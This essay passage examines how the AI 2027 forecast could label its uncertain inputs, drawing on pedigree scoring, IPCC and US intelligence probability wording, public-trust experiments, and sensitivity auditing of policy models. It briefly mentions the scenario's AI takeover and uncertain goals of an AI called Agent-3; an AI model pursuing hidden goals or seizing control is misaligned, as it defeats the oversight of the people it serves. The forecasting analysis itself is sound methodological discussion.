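Kokotajlo has said that he based this forecast almost entirely on intuition. It is therefore a reason to take his intuitions about AI seriously, but it can't support the simulations published with *AI 2027*, because no simulation produced it. *AI 2027* is also a harder test of his intuitions. He has pointed out that the 2021 story extended fairly ordinary trends, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then tries to describe what happens when AIs take over their own development.

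## Can labels show readers how good a number is?

A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust their intuitive numbers, but readers first have to know which numbers are intuitive. *AI 2027*'s timelines model started from a 15-minute time horizon, which came from METR's tests. In some runs, it also made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, a figure that didn't come from any test. The simulation treats both numbers the same way, and readers can't tell them apart from a chart of the results. Climate researchers and intelligence analysts have tried to solve the same problem with labels.

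### Numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *The NUSAP Categories*, set out part of a notation for numbers that scientists give to policymakers. Its name is an acronym of five things to state about a number. Here they are for the first doubling time in *AI 2027*'s model:

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 4.5 |
| Unit | What it counts | months |
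| Spread | The range of plausible values | 4 to 7, from METR's recent and long-run trends |
| Assessment | An overall judgment of the figure | closer to the recent trend, so possibly too fast |
| Pedigree | How somebody produced it, and how well evidence supports it | fitted to a short series of tests, then adjusted by judgment |

Forecasters usually give the first three. The last two are harder to fit on a chart, so readers often have to look for them in an appendix. The original model gave its 10% figure without even a spread.

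Researchers score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria so that they can compare it between numbers. *Uncertainty management in complex models* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2002) used the five below. "Proxy" means how closely the number measures the quantity the model needs.

| Score | Proxy | Data | Theory | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample, direct measurements | Well established | Best available practice | Against independent measurements of the same thing |
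| 3 | Good fit | Small sample, direct measurements | Accepted but partial | Reliable, commonly accepted | Against independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived | Partial, limited consensus | Acceptable, limited consensus | Against measurements that aren't independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Preliminary, unknown reliability | Weak or indirect |
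| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

### What 19 experts added to a sensitivity analysis

Van der Sluijs and colleagues tried the method on TIMER, a Dutch energy model that had helped produce emissions scenarios for the IPCC. They first ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the model's 300 inputs from 50% to 150% of their usual values. The analysis also captured how the effect of one input depended on the others. About a third of the inputs made a substantial difference to projected carbon dioxide emissions.

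That left about 100 inputs to worry about. The analysis also gave every input the same 50% margin, whether somebody had measured it carefully or made it up.

In June 2001, 19 experts met for two days in the Netherlands to judge the inputs themselves. The organisers had narrowed the list to 39 inputs, in 18 clusters. Three groups discussed the strengths and weaknesses of each one, then each expert scored it individually. They also rated how far a person's preferences, optimism or political aims could affect the chosen value.

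The researchers plotted each input's influence on emissions against the strength of its support. Three inputs came close to what they called the danger zone, where influence is high and support is low. One was structural change in the economy, which energy models represent very simply, with little theory or data behind it. The others were the population scenario and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without higher prices. A sensitivity analysis could show that these three inputs mattered, but not that they were less well supported than other inputs that mattered.

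The experts' scores also raised doubts about an input that had looked less important, TIMER's multiplier for the depletion of nuclear fuel. It had only a moderate effect on emissions, and the experts thought its support ranged from almost none to weak. Van der Sluijs and colleagues pointed out that when people understand something this badly, the model may represent it badly too, and a better version might affect the result much more. Sensitivity analysis takes the model's equations as given, so it can't detect this. The dispute over the climate models' quadratic damage function was about the same kind of error.

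The scores didn't separate the inputs very well, though, because most inputs averaged between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions also converged more within groups than between them, which suggests that a score depends partly on who is in the group. The researchers partly addressed these problems by diagramming the lowest and highest scores as well as calculating averages, to keep disagreement visible.

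All the participants who answered a survey afterwards wanted the method used again. They were specialists who had spent two days on it, so their approval doesn't show that a minister or a journalist would understand the diagrams. Nearly 20 years later, Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues (2021) were still proposing the method to people who build models for energy policy, along with sensitivity auditing, which also checks a model's framing and hidden assumptions.

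### Scoring three inputs from *AI 2027*

The same method works on the accelerating branch of *AI 2027*'s timelines model. One author, rather than a panel, assigned the scores below as an illustration. The strength column divides the total by the maximum of 20. The last column repeats TIMER's test, giving the months needed to get from 15 minutes to Lifland's target of ten years when the input is set to half and to one and a half times its usual value. With the usual values, it takes 37 months. As before, these figures leave out the model's research speedups.

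| Input | Proxy | Data | Theory | Method | Validation | Strength | Months, low and high input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 15 minutes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 38 and 36 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 18 and 55 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 51 and 28 |

The time horizon gets 3 for data because METR measured it directly, though on a fairly small set of tasks. It gets only 2 as a proxy because those tasks were better defined than most real work. The doubling time comes from the same tests, but the forecasters had to decide how much weight to give the recent trend. The 10% had an argument behind it that growth must accelerate at some point, but nothing established the rate. Lifland later compared the 10% with his own experience of coding, which might raise its method score from 0 to 1.

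Someone else could reasonably score all three differently. But the 10% is five points below the doubling time, so it would probably still rank last.

The shortening has the weakest evidence behind it and is also the biggest source of uncertainty. The sensitivity test hid this by varying both inputs by the same margin. In its last column, the doubling time moves the result by 37 months and the shortening by only 23, which would lead a modeler to work on the doubling time first. But the evidence limits the doubling time much more. METR's two trends put it between about four and seven months, which gives a wait of 33 to 57 months. Nothing rules out a shortening of zero, and the forecasters themselves gave substantial weight to steady doublings. If the shortening could be anything from 0% to 15%, the wait could be anything from 73 months down to 28.

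### How climate scientists and spies grade their claims

A policymaker is unlikely to read a matrix with 15 scores, so the IPCC uses words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales. *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement within it and among experts (low, medium or high), then combine the two ratings. *Likelihood* expresses a probability in words with fixed meanings.

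ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also requires analysts to explain separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. But its words have different meanings from the IPCC's.

| Wording | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
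| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

US intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely," while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not." An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which definitions each one uses.

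The two systems differ more seriously over what to do when the evidence is poor. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors to give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If the underlying processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them, authors should describe the evidence and agreement without giving even a confidence level. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. ODNI, by contrast, wants analysts to make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong.

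The IPCC's rules would have removed the percentages from the table of guesses about Agent-3's goals. A 50% from Kokotajlo and a 5% from Larsen would have become "limited evidence, low agreement", which is a fair description. But the rules would probably also have removed every probability from the timelines forecast, which seems worse. An official deciding whether to prepare for superhuman coders needs some idea of whether the chance is 3% or 30%, and will make up a figure if nobody supplies one. The US approach suits that official better, as long as the statement about confidence reaches them along with the probability.

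The corrected model gives about a 30% chance that superhuman coders will arrive by the end of 2027. A forecaster who followed the US rules could write that this is unlikely (20–45%), then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because no data show how quickly doublings get shorter. ODNI doesn't allow a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

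Another IPCC rule, which says authors should grade two findings separately when one depends on the other, would help with the whole scenario. Under this rule, *AI 2027* would label the recent growth of computing power "robust evidence", or something close to it, and the takeover "limited evidence". Readers would then have less reason to extend their trust in the chip figures to the claims about motives.

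### Experts get confused too

Intelligence analysts have struggled with their own labels. In 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in an estimate that included confidence levels but didn't explain them. Congress then required agencies to express their uncertainty properly, and the agencies spent more than a decade revising the instructions. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) concluded, in a 2019 paper released five years later, that the revisions had left analysts and readers confused. Agencies used different criteria, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default for most products.

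One problem is that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. In the paper's example, an analyst says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because an analyst with weak evidence shouldn't be almost certain. Low confidence fits a probability near the middle much better than one near 0% or 100%.

According to National Intelligence University, critics also complained that confidence levels convey a false sense of precision. A pedigree score can do the same. The 0.15 in the table above has two decimal places but is one person's opinion, so readers could trust it too much, even though the score is meant to expose unearned authority.

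The IPCC has had similar difficulties. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of its later reports, notes that critics said the IPCC applied its scales inconsistently and left the distinctions between them unclear. It adds that the IPCC had still not updated the framework since 2010.

### "Very likely" means about 70%

Even a label that experts apply perfectly doesn't inform readers who misunderstand it. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has tested the IPCC's likelihood terms for years. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability they thought the IPCC meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In one sentence, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would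 become more frequent, which means a chance of at least 90%. Fordham University reports that most participants took it to mean around 70%, and only a small minority gave an answer that fit the official definition.

This error makes people underestimate the chance of an outcome labelled "very likely" and overestimate the chance of one labelled "very unlikely". If readers moved "very unlikely" as far towards the middle as they move "very likely", a 5% risk of catastrophe would sound like a risk of about 25% or 30%, and the cautious wording would be more alarming than the number.

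A simple remedy is to print the numerical range next to the words. When the researchers did this, people understood the sentences considerably better, and for the most extreme terms the share of correct readings doubled. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC do this routinely and let authors give a narrower range where the data justify one. Readers would then at least learn the probability, though nothing about the evidence for it.

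### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may avoid labels because they expect readers to trust them less for admitting uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do, in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some also saw a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

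The table combines the four experiments. Each effect is the difference from the group that saw only the figure, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What people judged | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

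Numerical ranges made people see the figure as more uncertain but reduced trust only slightly, while vague statements reduced it considerably more. The researchers then repeated the test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about the unemployment rate. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made it seem slightly less certain, but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

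That is encouraging for honest forecasters, but the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how certain people thought a figure was, so readers may not take a caption like Aschenbrenner's "rough estimates" as a warning. In the second experiment, people also found the figure about equally uncertain whether the researchers halved the range or doubled it. They seem to have noticed the range without knowing how to interpret its width. If readers of AI forecasts are similar, they could see "2027 to 2029" and "2025 to after 2050" as closer in uncertainty than they are, although they may notice the width of a range that ends after 2050.

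*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, run early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the people who produced the figure, by 0.12 points.

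Their second study is closer to AI forecasting because it included a prediction. Some of the 2,309 participants in Britain read that about 591 people a day were expected to die in the coming week, and some of those also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The top of that range is nearly three times the bottom, yet people who saw it rated the prediction no more uncertain than people who saw only the single figure. They also trusted it no less, but this is weak evidence that readers will trust a number they see as uncertain, because the range didn't seem to make this one look more uncertain.

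Averages may also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which ranges made a government agency seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%.

These experiments all varied the stated spread of a number. Kerr and colleagues distinguish that spread from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind the number, which pedigree scores and IPCC confidence levels describe. The 15-minute time horizon and the 10% shortening could have equally wide ranges and still deserve very different amounts of trust. The results therefore support printing ranges, but they don't show whether readers would trust a number less if it were labeled "educated guess".

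### Lifland's disclaimer

Lifland worried that a disclaimer would make outsiders dismiss the timelines forecast. He had some reason to expect a loss of trust, because saying that a forecast depends on intuition gives no quantities. In that respect it resembles "it could be somewhat higher or lower", the kind of wording that did worst in these experiments. But he also suspected himself of motivated reasoning, and admitted that he had been frustrated when other people's forecasts left out the same information. He hadn't thought earlier of adding a prominent warning, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that AGI forecasts rely on intuitive estimates.

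But some loss of trust would have been justified. A reader who believed the original model's 55% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, then lowered it to 30% after seeing a disclaimer, would have matched the corrected model's estimate.

One critic suggested a footnote saying that the graphs were "for illustrative purposes only". Lifland rejected this as too strong, because most of the graphs came from a real model to which he gave substantial weight. The team eventually added a more accurate warning about relying substantially on intuitive judgment. The model released in December 2025 came with an even plainer acknowledgment that only some of its parameters rest on data.

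A warning about a whole model applies equally to its good and bad parts, so a reader who takes it seriously will trust both METR's measurements and the guesses less. Labels on individual inputs avoid this problem. If "measured on a small set of tasks" stood beside the 15 minutes and "educated guess, never tested" beside the 10%, a sceptic could reject the second number, keep the first, and rerun the model to see how the result changed.

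## What would an audit of a scenario's model check?

When a number is labeled as a guess, readers still don't know how much it affects the result or whether the modelers left something out. Sensitivity analysis can measure that effect, and sensitivity auditing can also help find what is missing.

### How much does each input matter?

This example uses a simplified version of *AI 2027*'s time-horizon method, starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It treats two inputs as uncertain. A superhuman coder might need Jurkovic's time horizon of a month and a half or Lifland's ten years, and each doubling might take as long as the last or 10% less. The example treats all four combinations as equally likely and again leaves out research speedups. The waits in months are as follows.

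| | Target of 1.5 months | Target of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doublings | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

The average wait is 46 months. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that figure, is

(1² + 27² + 17² + 9²) / 4 = 275.

An input's first-order index is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the input's true value:

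S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, X is the input, and E[Y|X] is the average output for a given value of X. The average wait is 59 months if doublings are steady and 33 if they get shorter. Both are 13 months from 46, so the variance of these averages is 13² = 169, and

S = 169 / 275 ≈ 0.61.

For the target, the averages are 37 and 55 months, which gives 81 / 275 ≈ 0.29. Finding out whether doublings get shorter would therefore remove about twice as much uncertainty as settling the target.

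The two indices add up to about 0.91. The remaining 0.09 comes from an interaction, so the effect of one input depends on the other. The longer target adds 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but only 8 if it gets shorter.

A modeler who changed one input at a time could miss this interaction. Starting from 29 months, the longer target adds 8 and steady doublings add 16, which suggests that both changes together would give 53 months, but they give 73. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, borrow a comparison to testing a scaffold made of several joined ladders, which nobody should do by shaking one ladder at a time. The problem gets worse as models gain inputs. Ten inputs with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and changing one input at a time from a fixed starting point tries only 11 of them.

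### From analysis to auditing

Even varying everything together can't expose a mistake that all the runs share, as with the climate models' damage functions. Saltelli and colleagues cite a model that the US government used to assess a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models, and its builders assumed that water seeped down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, so the water must have moved at around three metres a year, about 3,000 times the top of the assumed range. The builders had treated the rock as uniform, but it had cracks that let water through faster.

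Saltelli and his co-authors therefore proposed seven rules for auditing models that people use in policy:

1. Check whether somebody is using the model to impress or confuse people instead of to explain.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including any that the modelers have forgotten they made.
3. Look for uncertainty that the modelers played down to get a definite answer.
4. Find the assumptions that most affect the result before critics do.
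5. Aim for transparency, so that outsiders can reproduce the results.
6. Do the right sums, which matters more than doing the sums right.
7. Focus on the main question, and vary all the assumptions together.

The paper's title, which refers to the first rule, comes from a novel by Alessandro Manzoni in which a priest tries to confuse a young man with Latin. The paper also recommends that audits include people from other disciplines and people with a stake in the decision, because specialists who share a model's assumptions may not notice them.

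Saltelli later led a shorter manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature* early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It gave five principles, each with examples. Theodore Porter, the historian who wrote *Trust in Numbers*, was one of its 22 authors.

| Principle | Advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations | Estimates of future irrigated land then differed more than fivefold |
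| Hubris | Don't assume that more detail means better predictions | Yucca Mountain's 286 sub-models |
| Framing | Match the model to its purpose, and admit the values behind it | A beach-erosion model that users could easily manipulate to favour engineering projects |
| Consequences | Don't let one precise number push other considerations out of view | A forecast of 510,000 British deaths, when varying a single input gave 410,000 to 550,000 |
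| Unknowns | Say so when nobody knows | Anthony Fauci telling a politician that no number could answer the question |

The manifesto also criticizes a World Health Organization projection of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa. The projection came from raising ten probabilities by 10% each, as if all were equally uncertain. The sensitivity analysis of TIMER, the Dutch energy model, had the same weakness.

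### Half a case of leukaemia a year

Auditors have applied these ideas to real policy models. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government asked its public health institute how many extra cases there would be if the power lines were the cause. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, compared with a national total of about 110.

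According to Saltelli and colleagues, a team led by de Jong later identified 35 assumptions behind that figure, some of which the institute's report had not stated. Experts, including some from the institute, then ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result and scored the evidence for each. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. If they don't, the answer is zero, which is outside the range of 0.4 to 0.5.

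The workshop also found that the worst problems were in numbers the institute had borrowed from other fields and used as inputs, such as estimates of how much more common leukaemia was near power lines. Checking only the institute's arithmetic would have missed these problems.

Another audit examined an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident and found 30 calculation steps and assumptions. When the auditors explained these to people with a stake in the policy, most did not accept the model as a useful guide because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. This shows that people outside a field can form a view about a model once somebody lists its assumptions. It doesn't prove the model was bad, since opponents of a policy have reasons to reject the model that supports it.

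### *AI 2027* against the seven rules

Nobody appears to have published a formal sensitivity audit of any AI forecasting model in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets people explore an earlier model, includes a sensitivity analysis but describes it as "superficial". However, *AI 2027*'s forecasters and their critics did check the scenario's timelines model in many of the ways an audit would.

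| Rule | Authors | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use in argument | Called the whole task impossible; added a disclaimer in December 2025 | titotal found that a widely shared graph hadn't come from the model |
| 2. Assumptions | Listed most inputs, with reasons | Peter Johnson prompted a better treatment of diminishing returns |
| 3. Hidden uncertainty | Gave most inputs a range | titotal objected that the 10% shortening had none |
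| 4. Sensitive assumptions | Tested the accelerating curve a month after publication | A Reddit user tried starting from 15 nanoseconds |
| 5. Transparency | Published the code and a long write-up | titotal worked out equations that the write-up hadn't given |
| 6. Right question | Stated conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown | No full check |
| 7. Everything together | Drew most inputs at random in each run | No published calculation of each input's share of the variance |

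The authors did best on transparency, which made most of the outside checks possible. Their main failing on the fourth rule was timing, because critics had already begun finding the problems by the time Lifland added a test of the model's two sources of acceleration to the write-up in May 2025. He ran the model with and without the shrinking doublings and AI's help with research, and also removed both at once. Removing both was better than only changing one thing at a time, because it could show how the two sources worked together.

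The May update also listed how much each of seven changes to the model moved the median date. For the time-horizon method, the separate effects listed on Lifland and Jurkovic's page add up to 21 months, but the median moved by only 18. Lifland explained that the estimates were imprecise because each came from 5,000 simulations. Interactions between the changes could also produce a gap, and the update doesn't separate the two causes.

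One of the seven changes gave the 10% shortening a range for the first time, and it moved the median by only a month. The input could still matter, because a range can make both very early and very late dates more likely without moving the median. An auditor would therefore ask for the first-order index, which measures an input's contribution to the spread, as well as the change in the median.

The authors had handled another part of the spread well. Their more complicated method added up several gaps between test performance and real work, and they drew the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7. If one skill proves hard for AIs to learn, others probably will too. Independent draws would have let the errors cancel and made the forecast look too certain. An auditor would need to allow for this correlation, because the simple division of variance used above assumes independent inputs.

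### Who chose the question?

The forecast gives the date when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder if no government or company slows progress and no catastrophe or serious supply problem intervenes. The authors chose both the milestone and the conditions. The FutureSearch forecasters supplied their own numbers, but for a question they had not set.

Officials might have asked a different question. Someone responsible for defending hospitals against cyberattacks may care more about a cheap AI that can break into old software than about one that can replace the best engineer at an AI company. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". That condition is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what would happen otherwise. But readers can easily lose it between the appendix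 and a headline, as they could with the condition that power lines cause leukaemia.

No critic seems to have systematically examined the choice of question. titotal concentrated on the code that generated the dates, and most other technical critics also accepted the milestone and argued about when it would arrive. An audit that included officials and working engineers might have started with what they would do differently if the date were 2028 instead of 2032.

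### Was the extra detail worth it?

titotal did raise the question of complexity, arguing that a complicated model has to justify its complications. The main target was the step in which AIs match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland accepted that this step perhaps didn't belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version that he and his colleagues had built before METR published its paper on time horizons. But he still thought it important to make a best guess about every factor that mattered.

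The manifesto supports titotal, up to a point. Its authors warn that each extra parameter brings its own uncertainty. Suppose a forecast multiplies five independent inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of two. The result is then typically wrong by a factor of about

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

Removing three of the inputs would cut the calculated uncertainty to 2^√2 ≈ 2.7, but not the actual uncertainty. If the three factors affect the real outcome, leaving them out amounts to assuming a value for each and treating it as known. A simple model is better when the missing factors barely matter or when nobody can estimate them well enough to improve the prediction.

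Some modelers criticized the manifesto when it came out. Saltelli told his university that he had expected more criticism, because many modelers are committed to building ever larger models, which eventually become too big and slow for anyone to study (UOC, 2020). The AI Futures Project's model hasn't reached that point. Visitors to its website can change the inputs, and the five main sliders control the ones that matter most.

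Lifland and colleagues report that their three-parameter model of coding uplift, described earlier, gives results similar to those of the full model. The full model's other parameters therefore seem to have had little effect on the central estimate for the date of automated coding. They may still be necessary for forecasting what happens afterwards, which the three-parameter model doesn't attempt. However, the same people chose the inputs for both models, as they did for the team's three forecasting methods.

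Nobody appears to have tested whether the detail makes the forecasts more accurate. The team could test this by recording both models' predictions of coding uplift six months ahead, then comparing their errors. They would need to repeat the test several times, because either model could be more accurate once by luck.

### Is there time for an audit?

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year, so a year-long audit would describe a model no longer in use. Lifland similarly said that more tests would have delayed publication.

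The calculations themselves are cheap, however. The standard sampling scheme, which Ionworks' *sensitivity analysis* describes in a guide for software users, starts with two independent sets of random inputs. The modeler then swaps one input at a time between the sets and reruns the model. With N samples and k inputs, this takes about

N × (k + 2) runs.

titotal counted about 14 inputs in the more complicated timelines method. With 1,000 samples, a rough analysis would take 16,000 runs. Lifland's seven comparisons in May had already taken about 35,000 for each method.

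Looking for assumptions and questioning the framing take longer because people have to meet and argue. The experts who examined TIMER needed two days, plus the organisers' preparation. That is too much work for a blog post about dates, but not for a forecast meant for governments to read. The findings would also stay relevant for longer, since every revision has changed the parameters but kept the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

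### Whose side are the auditors on?

Auditors have political views, and some people want more uncertainty than the evidence supports. Saltelli and colleagues cite accounts of how tobacco companies exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking. They also mention risk assessment standards that the White House budget office proposed in 2006, which one critic called an attempt "to bog the process down, in the name of transparency". An AI company that opposed regulation could likewise delay each new rule by demanding another sensitivity analysis.

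This is a serious risk for the rules about persuasion and framing, where the answer depends on what the auditor thinks is important. It matters less for the calculations. If an auditor reports that one input accounts for 61% of the variance, opponents can rerun the model and check. They can also dispute the range the auditor gave that input, but that is an argument about a particular number.

Including auditors with opposing views would help, as long as they publish their disagreements instead of averaging their views. Auditors can also criticize both sides of a dispute, as Saltelli and a colleague did when they examined Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics. They concluded that both Stern and his opponents had used models to support positions they already held. The two auditors weren't necessarily neutral, but their complaint about the missing sensitivity analysis didn't depend on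 which side was right.

### Could an audit become a badge?

The most worrying objection is that passing an audit could give a forecast more unearned authority. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals, government agencies or regulators could ask modelers for proof of a sensitivity analysis. Such a rule would catch modelers who had done no analysis, but it would also encourage others to produce something that merely looked like one, and most readers couldn't tell the difference.

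In an anonymous online book of AI scenarios, the chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* gives the rate of AI progress a first-order index of 0.187 and a total index, which includes interactions, of 0.241. Yet it says the analysis varied each parameter "while holding others constant", a method that can't measure interactions. It also gives a political explanation for an interaction of −0.021, although with independent inputs an estimated share of variance can be negative only through sampling error. The book is obscure and isn't evidence about other forecasts, but a reader who didn't know the method could see the technical terms and three decimal places and easily miss these problems.

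Saltelli and colleagues never meant their rules to certify a model. They wrote that there is "no guarantee that major blunders will be avoided", and hoped an audit would make people slightly more sceptical of models. A pass mark would probably make them less sceptical. Auditors could instead publish a few sentences that give the result and the assumption it depends on most. For the example at the start of this section, they could write that an AI reaches ten-year tasks in about three years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in about six if every doubling takes the same time. They could add that nobody has measured which assumption is right.
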